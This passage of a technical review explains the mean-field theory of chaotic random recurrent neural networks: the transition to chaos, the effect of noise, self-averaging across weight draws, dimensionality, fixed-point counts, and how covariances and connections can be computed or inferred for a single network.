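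"Stable" here refers to the statistics of the activity. In the chaotic state, each trajectory is unstable, yet the autocorrelation returns to the same curve after a disturbance.

### A worked example near the transition

Just above the critical gain one can solve everything by hand. Write g = 1 + ε with ε small. The activity is then weak, and one can replace tanh(x) with the first few terms of its power series. To the order needed, the potential is

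$$V(\Delta)\approx\big[-1+g^2(1-2\Delta(0)+5\Delta(0)^2)\big]\frac{\Delta^2}{2}+\frac{g^2\Delta^4}{6}.$$

Setting V(Δ(0)) = 0 and keeping the largest terms gives 2ε = 2Δ(0), so Δ(0) = ε. With this value the potential simplifies to

$$V(\Delta)\approx-\frac{\varepsilon^2\Delta^2}{6}+\frac{\Delta^4}{6}.$$

The total energy is zero, so the particle's speed at each position is √(−2V), or Δ√(ε² − Δ²)/√3. The motion that starts at ε and has this speed is

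$$\Delta(\tau)=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sech}\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\tau}{\sqrt3}\right),$$

where sech is 1/cosh, a bell-shaped curve with exponential tails. For the Lyapunov exponent one needs W, which is minus the second derivative of V along this motion:

$$W(\tau)=\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}-2\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{sech}^2\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\tau}{\sqrt3}\right).$$

Physicists know the energy levels of this potential exactly. The lowest solution is ψ = sech²(ετ/√3), with E₀ = −ε², and so

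$$\lambda=-1+\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}\approx\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}.$$

Pazó gives the same law for λ. In *Dynamics of random recurrent neural networks*, Mato, Rigatuso and Torroba (2026) derive the same sech curve for a broader family of output functions.

As g falls toward 1, the fluctuations weaken and slow until they vanish, so the transition is continuous. The autocorrelation decays at a rate proportional to ε, while the copies separate at a rate proportional to ε². Close to the transition, a unit's activity therefore becomes unrelated to its past long before a small disturbance of the network has grown noticeably.

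These formulas keep only the leading terms in ε. The table compares them with a numerical solution of the full equations for g = 1.2. The decay time is the delay over which the autocorrelation falls by a factor of e once it is small.

| Quantity at g = 1.2 | Leading-order formula | Full equations |
|---|---|---|
| Variance Δ(0) | 0.20 | 0.243 |
| Decay time | 8.7 | about 11.5 |
| Largest Lyapunov exponent | 0.02 | about 0.012 |

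The formulas give the right order of magnitude, but a gain of 1.2 is already too far from the transition for them to be accurate. The exponent is more than 50% too large. Adding the next term in the expansion of Δ(0) gives ε + 7ε²/6, or 0.247, which removes most of the error in the variance. The leading term alone is off by about 1% at g = 1.01, and at g = 2 it gives 1 instead of 1.92.

Mato and colleagues combine the formulas into a direct relation between the exponent and the decay time, λ ≈ 3/(2 × decay time²), which is more accurate than either formula alone. For the accurate decay time of 11.5, it gives an exponent of 0.011.

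At very large gain, nearly every unit is saturated and tanh acts like a switch between −1 and 1, which allows a different approximation. Crisanti and Sompolinsky calculated this limit too, and found that the variance of x grows as about 0.73g² and the Lyapunov exponent as about 1.4 ln g, while the decay time stays finite at about 2.8. Strengthening the weights further therefore makes the copies separate faster without making a unit's activity decorrelate much faster.

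The threshold is sharp only in the limit of infinite N. Pazó followed one network of 1,000 units while slowly lowering the gain g. Its resting state was stable up to a gain of about 1.006 instead of 1. At a somewhat higher gain, chaos gave way to periodic activity, which the theory for infinite N rules out.

### Several populations and other output functions

Kadmon and Sompolinsky (2015), in *Transition to chaos in random neuronal networks*, asked whether the transition also occurs in networks that more closely resemble cortical circuits. Their networks have separate excitatory and inhibitory populations, non-negative firing rates, and sparse random connections. Each unit receives K connections on average, with strengths proportional to 1/√K.

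In such a network the total excitation and the total inhibition are both of order √K, far larger than the random fluctuations. The populations settle at firing rates at which these two inputs nearly cancel, leaving a remainder about as large as the fluctuations. This keeps the units from saturating, so the fluctuations still matter. The theory then applies with a separate autocorrelation for each population. A matrix replaces g², with entries g_kl²⟨φ′(x_l)²⟩ for the effect of population l on population k. A fixed point becomes unstable to random disturbances when the largest eigenvalue of this matrix reaches 1. The average rates of the populations must also be stable, which restricts the mean connection strengths. Within these limits, Kadmon and Sompolinsky found the same onset of chaos as in the single population.

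The result depends more on the output function than on the number of populations. When the firing rate rises sharply enough at its threshold, the transition disappears in the limit of large networks, and the network is chaotic even at small gain. The function's shape near threshold also determines how the decay time and the Lyapunov exponent behave close to the transition, so the ε²/2 law is not universal.

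Neurons in the brain send discrete spikes, so a network of them has no fixed point while any neuron fires. If the synapses respond much more slowly than the neurons fire, they average over many spikes. In that case, Kadmon and Sompolinsky found a sharp transition from constant to chaotically varying firing rates. With synapses of ordinary speed, the transition is gradual.

Even a smooth S-shaped function can change the kind of transition. Pazó replaced tanh(x) with tanh(x) + a tanh³(x). The added term leaves the slope at the origin equal to 1, so the resting state of a large network still becomes unstable at g = 1. Near the transition, the condition for a chaotic solution is

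$$g^2\approx\frac{1}{1+\varphi'''(0)\,\Delta(0)},$$

where φ‴(0) is the third derivative of the output function at zero. For tanh it is −2, so weak chaos requires g slightly above 1. For Pazó's function it is −2 + 6a, which is positive when a exceeds 1/3. The slope of the function then increases as one moves away from zero, so larger activity receives more amplification than small activity, and chaotic solutions exist below g = 1.

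For a = 1, chaos exists down to a gain of about 0.866. Between 0.866 and 1, a network can either rest or be chaotic, depending on its starting state. The chaos disappears abruptly at the lower end of this range, while its fluctuations still have a finite size and its Lyapunov exponent is still positive. Pazó confirmed this in simulations, which matched the theory more closely as the network grew.

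In one experiment he let a network of 4,000 units run chaotically at g = 0.92 and then scaled down the activity of all its units at once. The network returned to chaos if slightly more than 22.88% of the variance remained, but the activity died out if slightly less remained. This network's long-run behavior therefore depends on its starting state as well as on its gain and weights.

### Noise separates two thresholds

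Without noise, the resting state becomes unstable and chaos begins at the same gain. Mato and colleagues credit 2018 work by Schücker, Goedeke and Helias with discovering that noise makes these two events occur at different gains. In the noisy model, each unit receives its own random input as well as input from the network. To measure the Lyapunov exponent, one gives two copies of the network the same noise, so that any difference between them comes from their starting states.

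The first threshold concerns a single instant. Suppose one freezes the activity at some moment and asks whether any small difference between the copies would grow if φ′(x_j) kept its current value for every unit. The effective weights J_ij φ′(x_j) have variance g²⟨φ′(x)²⟩/N, so some difference grows when

$$g^2\langle\varphi'(x)^2\rangle>1.$$

Equivalently, W(0), the bottom of the well in the Schrödinger equation, is below zero. Chaos requires the lowest energy level to be below zero too, and that level is always above the bottom of the well, so a well that dips only slightly below zero is not enough. In the network, the directions in which differences grow keep changing with the activity, so a difference can grow for a while and still shrink in the long run.

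The particle picture explains why the two thresholds coincide without noise. White noise of strength 2D, which has no correlation in time, gives the particle a sudden push at τ = 0, so its velocity jumps from D to −D there instead of passing smoothly through zero. The velocity then no longer solves the Schrödinger equation at τ = 0, and the earlier proof that an energy level lies below zero fails.

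For white noise, Mato and colleagues derive the onset of chaos as the gain at which

$$g^2\langle\varphi(x)^2\rangle=\Delta(0),$$

where φ is the output function. Chaos thus begins when the input from the rest of the network has as much variance as x itself. When the noise is weak, both thresholds lie above 1 by an amount proportional to √D, and the chaos threshold lies about 1.5 times as far above it. For tanh with D = 0.01, their formulas put local instability at a gain of about 1.08 and chaos at about 1.12.

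The gap can be much wider when the noise is strong. In one set of simulations with 4,000 units, Mato and colleagues used an S-shaped function that levels off at about ±1.67 and noise with a variance of 10 and a correlation time of 2. Local instability began at a gain of 2.196 and chaos at 3.045. At a gain of 2.6, such a network amplifies some small differences at every moment, yet two copies that receive the same noise end up doing the same thing. (The number of dimensions that the activity occupies varied between draws in these simulations.)

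Slower noise narrows the gap between the two thresholds. Lengthening the noise's correlation time from 0.5 to 10, at fixed total strength, lowered the thresholds from about 2.5 and 4 to about 1.8 and 2.1. In the extreme case, each unit receives a random input that never changes. The particle then starts at rest again, so the original argument applies and the thresholds coincide, though at a gain above 1.

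Noise that varies in time also keeps the decay time finite. In the noiseless network, the decay time diverges as g approaches 1. With weak noise, it peaks near the onset of chaos at a value proportional to 1/√D. It still diverges when the random inputs are constant in time.

### Predicting one unit of a chaotic network

Yadav and colleagues showed for the error function that one unit's exact past can determine its future even in a chaotic network. This is consistent with a positive Lyapunov exponent, which describes how errors in the state of the whole network grow. Whether the past is enough depends on the unit's power spectrum, which is the Fourier transform of Δ(τ) and gives the strength of the unit's fluctuations at each frequency.

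In the limit of large N, x(t) is a Gaussian signal, and a classical theorem determines when the past of such a signal fixes its future. If S(ω) is the power at frequency ω, the future is completely determined when

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{\ln S(\omega)}{1+\omega^2}\,d\omega=-\infty.$$

A spectrum that falls off exponentially meets this condition. Its logarithm falls in proportion to ω, so the integrand shrinks only like 1/ω and the integral diverges. If the power at high frequencies falls off more slowly, the integral can be finite, and then the future can never be fully predicted from the past.

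Yadav and colleagues show that the smoothness of the output function determines which case applies. For the error function, the spectrum falls off exponentially. For tanh, it falls off a little more slowly, and the integral is finite. The worked example above doesn't show this difference, because the spectrum of its sech curve also falls off exponentially. The difference is in very weak, very fast fluctuations that the leading-order formula leaves out.

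The distinction is also fragile, because blurring tanh with a Gaussian, however narrow, makes the unit perfectly predictable in theory. But as the blur narrows, the time over which one can predict the unit at any fixed resolution shrinks toward zero. In practice, then, the question is how far ahead one can predict from a record of limited precision.

To answer it, Yadav and colleagues describe the recent past by a series of independent numbers built from the signal and its successive time derivatives, with each further number capturing finer detail. They tested the method on a simulated network of 10,000 units with the error function and g = 1.5. From a single unit's record, it forecast that unit better than a standard random process with the same decay time did. Using more numbers improved the accuracy, but the forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of their count, so one must roughly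 square the count to predict twice as far ahead.

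## What large random networks share and what differs between them

Dynamic mean-field theory averages over all networks in the ensemble, so its results describe a particular network only if that network is close to the average. Nearly every large network is close to the average for some quantities, such as the autocorrelation. But the correlation between a given pair of units is positive in some networks and negative in others, and averages to zero over the ensemble.

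### Variation between draws

Let Q_J be a quantity measured over a long time in the network with weights J, such as the mean squared output of its units. Its variance across draws is

$$\mathrm{Var}_J[Q]=\langle Q_J^2\rangle_J-\langle Q_J\rangle_J^2.$$

A quantity Q is self-averaging if its standard deviation across draws of the network becomes negligible compared with its typical size as N grows. The comparison with typical size matters because some quantities shrink as N grows. For example, the correlation between two given units has a variance of order 1/N across draws, which vanishes in the limit. But the correlation is itself only about 1/√N in size, so a new draw changes it by an amount comparable to its size, and it is not self-averaging.

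Ordinary mean-field theory gives the mean, ⟨Q_J⟩_J. The mean of the square comes from the same two-copy calculation that tests the stability of solutions. If the copies have unrelated starting states (and independent noise, if there is any), the average product of their two measurements for fixed weights is Q_J². Averaging over the weights then adds one new term to the path integral, which links the copies through

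$$C_{12}(t,t')=\frac1N\sum_{j}\tanh\big(x_j^{(1)}(t)\big)\tanh\big(x_j^{(2)}(t')\big),$$

where the superscripts number the copies.

In the chaotic state of the 1988 model, two copies of a network that start in different states become uncorrelated, so C₁₂ is zero at the saddle point. A given unit then receives independent inputs in the two copies. The average product of the two copies' autocorrelations therefore equals the product of their averages, and the variance vanishes in the limit of large N. This holds for a single unit's autocorrelation, measured over a long time, as well as for the average over units. Clark (2026), in *Linear equivalence of nonlinear recurrent neural networks*, puts the remaining differences between units at about 1/√N.

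If firing rates cannot be negative, each unit has its own constant average input, which depends on its incoming weights. The two copies share these constants, so C₁₂ is not zero. Because the constants differ between units, the units have different autocorrelations, even in an infinite network. Averages over all the units are still the same from one draw of the weights to the next.

How large a network must be depends on its gain. van Meegen, Kühn and Helias (2021), in *Large Deviations Approach to Random Recurrent Neuronal Networks*, calculated the variance across draws of q, the mean squared output. When the activity changes slowly, it is

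$$\mathrm{Var}_J[q]\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\varphi(x)^2]}{N\,\big(1-g^2\langle\varphi'(x)^2+\varphi(x)\varphi''(x)\rangle\big)^2},$$

where φ is the output function and the averages on the right are over a single unit of the mean-field theory. The numerator divided by N is the variance one would get from N independent units. The denominator accounts for feedback. If a draw happens to produce slightly stronger output, its units also receive slightly stronger input, which raises the output further. The formula matched simulations of ten draws well, except near g = 1, where finite networks become periodic, and at high gain, where the activity is no longer slow.

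For tanh and g = 1 + ε, the leading-order results from the previous section give 2ε² for the numerator's variance and 4ε² for the squared bracket. The standard deviation of q is therefore about 0.7/√N, however small ε is, while q itself is about ε. At g = 1.1, q varies between networks by roughly a fifth of its mean when N = 1,000, and by about 2% when N = 100,000. At g = 1.01 and N = 1,000, the formula gives a standard deviation larger than the mean, so the mean does not describe any single network of that size well.

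Simulation studies also have to separate differences between networks from measurement error. Mato and colleagues drew several weight matrices, ran each with several independent samples of noise, and split the variance of each result into variance between matrices and variance between runs of the same matrix. Only the variance between matrices is relevant to self-averaging, because the variance between runs would exist even if everyone used the same network.

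### What mathematicians have proved

The strongest proofs use large-deviation theory, which estimates how quickly the probability of an unusual outcome falls as a system grows. For a network, the outcome is the empirical distribution μ. To construct it, one records the trajectories of all N units and treats them as N samples from a distribution. Any average over units, including the autocorrelation, follows from μ. The theorems state, roughly, that

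$$P(\mu)\approx e^{-N H(\mu)},$$

where the rate function H is zero for the distribution that mean-field theory predicts and positive for all others. A departure with H = 0.01 has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 in a network of 1,000 units and less than 10⁻⁴³ in a network of 10,000.

P is the probability over both the random weights and the noise, but the bound also constrains individual networks. If a departure has total probability p, its probability over the noise alone can exceed √p for at most a fraction √p of the weight draws. For p = 10⁻⁴³, that fraction is less than 10⁻²¹.

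Ben Arous and Guionnet developed the method for the dynamics of spin glasses, and Moynot and Samuelides used it to prove the mean-field equations for random networks. Samuelides and Cessac explain the proof in a review. It starts with N unconnected units that receive only noise. Their trajectories are independent, so the probability of each empirical distribution μ follows from a classical theorem about independent samples. Connecting the units multiplies the probability of each set of trajectories by a factor. For given trajectories, the inputs are Gaussian and their covariance depends only on averages over units, so the factor depends only on μ. One can then compare the probabilities of different μ without following individual units.

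This argument requires noise. Without it, an unconnected unit has only one possible trajectory from each starting state, and no factor could turn that into the trajectories of a connected unit. Samuelides and Cessac note that the noise can be arbitrarily weak but not zero. Their proof also requires independent weights and discrete time. Ben Arous and Guionnet treated continuous time, but for a different model in which spins interact linearly and a steep potential keeps them within fixed bounds.

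All these results take N to infinity over a fixed time span T. The steady state and the Lyapunov exponent require the opposite order, with N fixed and time going to infinity. A finite network could follow the theory until time T and then depart from it, for example by settling into a cycle, without contradicting the theorems. The theorems therefore don't cover the noiseless chaotic network of 1988 over unlimited time.

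For that network, the evidence for self-averaging comes from the path-integral calculation and from simulations. Clark's derivation, for example, assumes that the network reaches a steady state in which time averages equal averages over starting states, and that certain limits can be taken in either order. Physicists have good reasons to believe such assumptions. The theory's autocorrelation closely matches simulations of single large networks, as in Schücker and colleagues' test with 5,000 units.

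### Estimating the gain from one network

van Meegen and colleagues derived the rate function with the methods of physics, for arbitrary output functions and for several populations:

$$H(\mu)=\int \mathcal{D}x\;\mu(x)\,\ln\frac{\mu(x)}{P_\mu(x)}.$$

P_μ is the distribution of trajectories of a single unit driven by Gaussian input, with covariance calculated from μ, plus any external noise. H is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero when the input generated by μ produces μ again, which is the self-consistency condition of mean-field theory. The formula agrees with Ben Arous and Guionnet's rigorous result in the special case they treated.

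Because H gives the probability of the observed activity for any values of g and the noise strength D, one can also search for the values that make the observed activity most probable. In a steady state, the answer has a simple form. The total input to a unit is dx/dt + x, and its average power at frequency ω must satisfy

$$S_{\dot x+x}(\omega)=2D+g^2\,S_{\varphi}(\omega),$$

where S_φ is the average power of the output. Plotting the input's power against the output's power, with one point per frequency, gives a straight line. Its slope is g² and its intercept is 2D. van Meegen and colleagues recovered both parameters in this way from simulated networks of 10,000 units, each observed for 1,000 units of time.

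The method works because power spectra averaged over units are self-averaging, meaning that they are nearly the same for any draw of the weights with the same gain. For the same reason, the method cannot recover individual weights. It also requires the correct single-unit equation. If the leak or the output function is unknown, one has to fit several candidate equations and compare them.

With two populations, the same approach can estimate connection strengths within and between them. In simulations with 5,000 units per population, it distinguished two unconnected populations from a pair in which one was active only because of input from the other. This worked because the two populations had different spectra (their time constants were 5 and 1). If the spectra are nearly the same, the data determine only the total strength of the input to each population, and any division of that total between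 the two sources fits equally well.

### Shared and individual quantities

The table sorts the properties of the 1988 model and its noise-driven versions by whether they are the same in almost every large random network.

| | Shared by large draws | Different in each draw |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | Autocorrelation over a long time | Trajectory |
| Pairs of units | Typical size of a correlation | Sign and size of a particular pair's correlation |
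| Activity of the whole network | Number of dimensions | Directions of those dimensions |
| Sensitivity | Largest Lyapunov exponent | Which small disturbance grows fastest at a given moment |
| Fixed points | Growth rate of their number, distance from rest | Positions |

A symmetry explains why the ensemble cannot determine the sign of the correlation between two units. Suppose the sign of every weight into or out of unit 17 is reversed in one draw, except for the unit's connection to itself. Gaussian weights are as likely to be positive as negative, so the new network is exactly as probable as the original. Because tanh is odd, the two networks can have the same activity except that unit 17's activity has the opposite sign. All its correlations with other units then change sign, so each of them averages to zero over draws.

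Correlations between pairs of units are individually small, but together they have a visible effect on the network as a whole. In a network of N units, the sum of all squared covariances includes N terms of order one from single units and about N² terms of order 1/N from pairs. Each group adds up to order N, so the many weak correlations contribute at the same order as the variances.

### How many dimensions the activity occupies

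The covariance matrix lists the covariances of all pairs of units. Its eigenvectors are the independent directions in which the activity varies, and its eigenvalues λ_i are the variances along them. The participation fraction

$$D=\frac{1}{N}\,\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

measures how evenly the variance is spread. If k directions had equal variance and the rest had none, D would be k/N.

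Clark, Abbott and Litwin-Kumar (2023) found a way to calculate this number for chaotic networks. They added two units to a large network and followed the influence of each on the other to obtain the average squared covariance of a pair. Shen and Hu (2025), in *Covariance Spectrum in Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks*, extended the calculation to networks with noise and found that, for fluctuations at frequency ω,

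$$D(\omega)=\left(1-\frac{g_{\text{eff}}^2}{1+\omega^2}\right)^2,\qquad g_{\text{eff}}=g\,\langle\varphi'(x)\rangle.$$

The effective coupling g_eff is the gain g multiplied by the average slope of the output function, tanh. It is lower than g because tanh flattens when activity is large, and it is always below 1. Without the nonlinearity, the slope is 1 and the formula becomes that of a linear network.

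Consider a noise-driven network with an effective coupling of 0.8. At zero frequency, which corresponds to averaging the output over very long windows, the participation fraction is

$$D(0)=(1-0.64)^2=0.1296,$$

or about 13%. Almost every large draw has this value, so the slow fluctuations of 10,000 units occupy about 1,300 dimensions. Faster fluctuations spread over more directions. At ω = 1 the fraction is (1 − 0.32)², or about 46%.

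The 1,300 dimensions point in different directions in each draw. Rotating a Gaussian weight matrix in the N-dimensional space of activities gives another, equally probable weight matrix, and under Shen and Hu's formula (described below), the covariance matrix rotates with it. The ensemble therefore has no preferred directions, so knowing the directions in one network doesn't help find those in another.

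The dimension at zero frequency is also tied to how long the activity remembers its past. At long delays the autocorrelation Δ is small and C is approximately ⟨φ′⟩²Δ, so the closed equation reduces to Δ″ = (1 − g_eff²)Δ. The decay time is then 1/√(1 − g_eff²), and

$$D(0)=\frac{1}{(\text{decay time})^4},$$

a relation Mato and colleagues derive for networks with noise of any correlation time. An effective coupling of 0.8 gives a decay time of about 1.67, and the fourth power of its inverse is again 13%.

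This relation shows how large a network must be to reach the limiting value. In the noiseless network with g = 1.2, the decay time is about 11.5, which makes D(0) about 1 in 17,500. For N = 1000 the formula would predict 0.06 dimensions, which is impossible because the participation fraction is at least 1/N, or one dimension. A network this close to the transition would need far more than 17,500 units to reach the limit. Mato and colleagues also found sizable finite-size effects in their simulations.

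Shen and Hu calculated the covariance spectrum, the full distribution of the covariance matrix's eigenvalues, which contains more information than the dimension. It is also the same for almost every large draw. Researchers had already fitted a linear theory of this spectrum, with the coupling strength g as its only parameter, to brain recordings from zebrafish, mice and humans. Shen and Hu showed that the linear theory also gives the spectrum of nonlinear networks if g is replaced by an effective coupling, g_eff. A fit therefore estimates g_eff, not the strength of the weights.

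Shen and Hu also found that the effective coupling, g_eff, stays close to 1 throughout the chaotic state, because stronger weights drive the units further into the flat parts of tanh. In Clark's simulations, which use an error-function output, a gain of 2.5 corresponds to an effective coupling of 0.96. Some recordings have spectra that look as if the brain were tuned to the edge of instability, and Shen and Hu suggest that chaotic activity might produce these spectra without tuning.

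### How many fixed points there are

Above the critical gain, a large network has an enormous number of fixed points, all unstable. Stubenrauch, Keup and colleagues (2023), in *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks*, calculated that their average number grows as e^{cN}. Just above the transition, the rate is

$$c\approx\Big(\frac23\Big)^4\varepsilon^3\approx0.2\,\varepsilon^3,$$

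and at very large gain it approaches about 0.26. At g = 1.1, one would have to add about 5,000 units to multiply the number by e. At very large gain, a network of only 100 units would have on the order of 10¹¹ fixed points.

An earlier calculation had found that c and the Lyapunov exponent agree near the transition, which suggested that the abundance of fixed points and the chaos were closely linked. The new calculation gives a much smaller c. At ε = 0.1, c is 0.0002, while the Lyapunov exponent, which is about ε²/2, is 0.005. Stubenrauch and colleagues also found that a network can have exponentially many fixed points without being chaotic if each unit receives a strong constant random input.

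The average number of fixed points may differ from the number in a typical draw. Suppose that a tiny share e^{−0.1N} of the draws had e^{0.3N} fixed points each and all the others had e^{0.1N}. The average would grow as e^{0.2N}, much faster than the number in almost every network. The calculated c is therefore an upper limit on the typical growth rate. Numerical searches by Stubenrauch and colleagues suggest that the two rates are close. Even if the rate is the same in all large draws, the number of fixed points can differ. For N = 100, a difference of 0.01 in the rate changes the number by a factor of 2.7.

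One test of the theory used a single randomly drawn network of 100 units, with g = 4 and weak constant inputs. A computer search found about 40,000 of its fixed points. The distribution of the units' activities, averaged over these points, closely matched the theory's prediction, and even individual fixed points had nearly the predicted distribution.

In the N-dimensional space of activities, almost all the fixed points are at nearly the same distance from the origin, so they form a thin shell. The trajectory stays in another thin shell farther out. For infinite N the shells don't overlap, and both radii are the same in every draw of the weights. A fixed point's position on its shell depends on the particular weights, and the ensemble theory doesn't determine it. Stubenrauch and colleagues had to search for the fixed points numerically, starting from many random states until they found almost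 no new fixed points.

The positions of a network's fixed points matter for its dynamics. At g = 5 and N = 100, a linear approximation around the nearest fixed point predicted the direction and speed of the trajectory with an average correlation of about 0.5. Stubenrauch and colleagues propose describing a trajectory by the sequence of fixed points it passes. This description would be specific to one network, because a network with different random connections has its fixed points elsewhere.

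A seminar abstract on World Wide, a website that lists scientific talks, describes a similar result for balanced networks of threshold-linear units, whose output is zero below a threshold and rises linearly above it. Their chaotic state has exponentially many fixed points, all saddles with only a small fraction of unstable directions. The points are strongly correlated and occupy a small region of the space, even though the connections are completely random.

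### Calculating one network's correlations from its weights

The ensemble cannot determine the correlation between units 17 and 402, but someone who knows the weights can calculate it. Shen and Hu proposed a formula for the entire covariance matrix that holds for each individual draw. At zero frequency, it is

$$\mathbf{C}(0)=(1-g_{\text{eff}}^2)\,S_\varphi(0)\,(\mathbf I-\beta\mathbf J)^{-1}(\mathbf I-\beta\mathbf J^{T})^{-1},\qquad \beta=\langle\varphi'(x)\rangle,$$

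where **J** is the weight matrix, **J**ᵀ is its transpose, **I** is the identity matrix and S_φ(0) is the power of the output at zero frequency. Mean-field theory supplies β, g_eff and S_φ(0), which are the same for all large draws. Only **J** is specific to the network. A similar formula holds at every other frequency.

The same expression gives the covariances of a linear network with weights **J** whose units receive independent noise. To see where the noise comes from in a chaotic network without any, split each unit's output into a part proportional to x and a remainder:

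$$\tanh(x_i)=\beta x_i+r_i.$$

For a Gaussian x, this choice of β makes the remainder uncorrelated with x. The linear parts carry signals as they would in a linear network. The remainders of two different units have a correlation of at most order 1/N, compared with 1/√N for their outputs, so they act like independent noise even though the network generates them.

Shen and Hu tested the formula in simulations and gave a heuristic argument for it. Clark derived it by adding two units to a large network. The difficult step was to show that echoes of one unit's activity, returning through the rest of the network, do not create larger correlations between the remainders. Clark reports that A. J. Wakhloo, in *Solution of a chaotic neural network at fixed connectivity* (2026), independently derived the formula for the 1988 model with a diagram-based expansion. Wakhloo also obtained correlations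 among more than two units. To leading order, the average product of four different units' outputs is the sum of three terms, one for each way of pairing the units. Each term is the product of the two pairs' covariances.

Expanding the inverse matrices shows how a correlation depends on the wiring:

$$(\mathbf I-\beta\mathbf J)^{-1}=\mathbf I+\beta\mathbf J+\beta^2\mathbf J^2+\dots$$

The term with **J** represents direct connections, the term with **J**² represents paths through one intermediate unit, and so on. A term with h steps has typical entries of size g_eff^h/√N. Ten-step paths contribute about a tenth as much as an unattenuated direct connection when g_eff = 0.8, and about two thirds as much when g_eff = 0.96. In a strongly chaotic network, the correlation between two units therefore depends on many long paths and usually cannot be traced to the connection between them.

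Clark compared the formula with simulations of chaotic networks of 100 to 10,000 units, with the error function as the activation function and g = 2.5. The formula's error should be of order 1/N, so relative to the correlations it should shrink like 1/√N. In the simulations, the relative error fell a little more slowly, with exponents between −0.39 and −0.44. At that rate, making a network 100 times larger reduces the relative error by a factor of 6 to 8, rather than the expected 10. Clark attributes the difference to the effective coupling being close to 1. Adding noise lowered the effective coupling to 0.79 and brought the exponent to −0.49, close to the predicted −0.5.

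The formula requires independent weights, a steady state and a large, typical draw. For a linear network, it would be exact for any weights that keep the network stable. In the nonlinear case, β comes from the ensemble, so the formula would be wrong for the rare draw whose weights are all close to zero. Shen and Hu extended the approach to sparse networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory units and to partially symmetric weights.

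In networks where the outputs do not average to zero, one can also calculate the mean output of each unit. If m_i is the mean output of unit i and b_i is a constant input, then approximately

$$m_i=M\Big(b_i+\sum_jJ_{ij}\,m_j\Big),$$

where the function M comes from mean-field theory. This gives N equations for N unknowns, with the actual weights in them. Clark tested the equation in networks with non-negative rates, in networks whose weights change with activity, and in a model of competing species. Its error fell roughly as 1/√N in all of them.

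These statistics are all averages over a long time. The covariance between units 17 and 402 shows whether they tend to rise together, but not whether either is rising now. Finding unit 17's trajectory still requires knowing the network's state at some moment and simulating it from there, and chaos limits how far ahead the simulation can be trusted. Covariances also aren't enough to determine whether the network is chaotic, because a stable linear network with suitable noise can have the same covariance matrix.

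### Recovering connections from activity

One can also run the calculation in the other direction and infer connections from correlations. Wakhloo and Mizera (2026), in *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*, derived a covariance formula of the same kind for a broad class of networks, including networks of spiking neurons. The random weights in it are fixed, with no average over draws. At high frequencies it simplifies to

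$$C_{ij}(\omega)\approx V_{ij}(\omega)\,C_{jj}(\omega)+C_{ii}(\omega)\,V_{ji}^*(\omega),$$

where the asterisk denotes the complex conjugate. The effective connection V_ij is the weight from j to i combined with the filtering of the synapse and the response of the receiving neuron. Each step along a path weakens fast signals, so at high frequencies the indirect paths fade and the direct connections remain. This removes the main obstacle to reading connections from correlations, at least when one can measure fast correlations precisely enough.

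Wakhloo and Mizera tried this on a simulated network of 1,000 excitatory and inhibitory spiking neurons. They recorded 200 of them for 5.6 hours of simulated time and reconstructed the effective connections between pairs without observing the other 800. Their method estimates particular connections, while van Meegen and colleagues' method estimates the strength of the weights in general.

The method applies only while the neurons fire asynchronously and the network's statistics are steady. The weights may contain a low-rank structure besides the random part, but the collective activity along that structure must stay near a stable fixed point. A network can meet this condition with one input and violate it with another, so the method may apply to some recordings of a network and not to others.

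## Networks whose behavior depends on the particular draw

If the activity of a simulated random network of 4,000 units doesn't match dynamic mean-field theory, the network may be too small, in which case the mismatch shrinks as N grows. The measured quantity may not be self-averaging, in which case its value changes from draw to draw however large the networks are. Or the network may belong to a narrower ensemble than the theory assumed, such as networks in which each unit's incoming weights add up to zero. Large networks from that ensemble agree with one another but not with the prediction. Telling these cases apart requires simulating several draws at several sizes, and even that can be inconclusive if convergence is slow.

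### Slow convergence with size

Finite-size effects are the differences between a finite network and the limit of infinite N. They can be large near a transition, as in Pazó's network of 1,000 units, which became periodic just above the critical gain.

Mato and colleagues found large finite-size effects much further from the transition, in noise-driven networks whose units do not saturate. A unit's output grows like |x|^p for large x, where p = 0 gives a saturating function and p = 1 a linear one. For each network, they ran 200 simulations with different starting states and noise, and kept the final state of each. They then calculated the share of the variance among these 200 states that lies along the direction of greatest spread. A share near 1 means that the network's state varies almost entirely along one line.

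With p = 0.8 and a gain of 3.5, this share ranged from 0.219 to 0.999 across five weight matrices at N = 4,000. Activity was therefore almost one-dimensional in some of these networks and spread over many directions in others. The average share fell from 0.732 at N = 4,000 to 0.311 at N = 8,000 and 0.259 at N = 12,000, but at N = 12,000 the share still ranged from 0.171 to 0.490 across networks.

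The share does not always fall steadily as networks grow. With p = 0.6 and a gain of 5, its average over five matrices was 0.185 at N = 2,000, rose to 0.389 at N = 4,000, and fell to 0.083 at N = 12,000. At N = 4,000, the states of three of the five networks formed two separate clusters, which looked like two preferred patterns of activity. The clusters were gone at N = 8,000, but someone who had stopped at 4,000 units could easily have assumed that they persist in larger networks from the same ensemble.

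Mato and colleagues decline to conclude that self-averaging fails at infinite size. That would require choosing one quantity and calculating how its variance across draws changes as N grows, and they had only five matrices and four sizes. Each share is also a rough estimate, because it came from only 200 states. The matrices at different sizes were not independent, because each smaller network used a rescaled corner of the same 12,000 × 12,000 matrix. The average share was still falling at the largest size, as one would expect if the networks were simply too small.

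Convergence may take so many units because activity decays slowly. The more slowly it decays, the larger a network must be to reach its limiting dimension. In Mato and colleagues' simulations, activity decays very slowly when p is close to 1 and the gain is high.

### A structured pair of vectors

In some networks, differences between draws persist at any size, and one can see why. Landau and Sompolinsky (2018), in *Coherent chaos in a recurrent neural network with structured connectivity*, wanted a chaotic network whose units fluctuate together, as neurons in the cortex often do. In the 1988 model the units are nearly independent, so their fluctuations cancel in any average over the population. Landau and Sompolinsky therefore added a structured part to the random weights (learning can also produce such a part). The weight from unit j to unit i becomes

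$$J_{ij}+\frac{J_1}{\sqrt N}\,\xi_i\,\nu_j,$$

where J_ij is random with variance g²/N, as before, and J₁ is the strength of the structure. Each ξ_i is +1 or −1, and the numbers ν_j have an average square of 1. The structured part forms a weighted sum of all the outputs, using the ν_j as weights, and sends the result to every unit with the sign ξ_i. This produces coherent activity along ξ,

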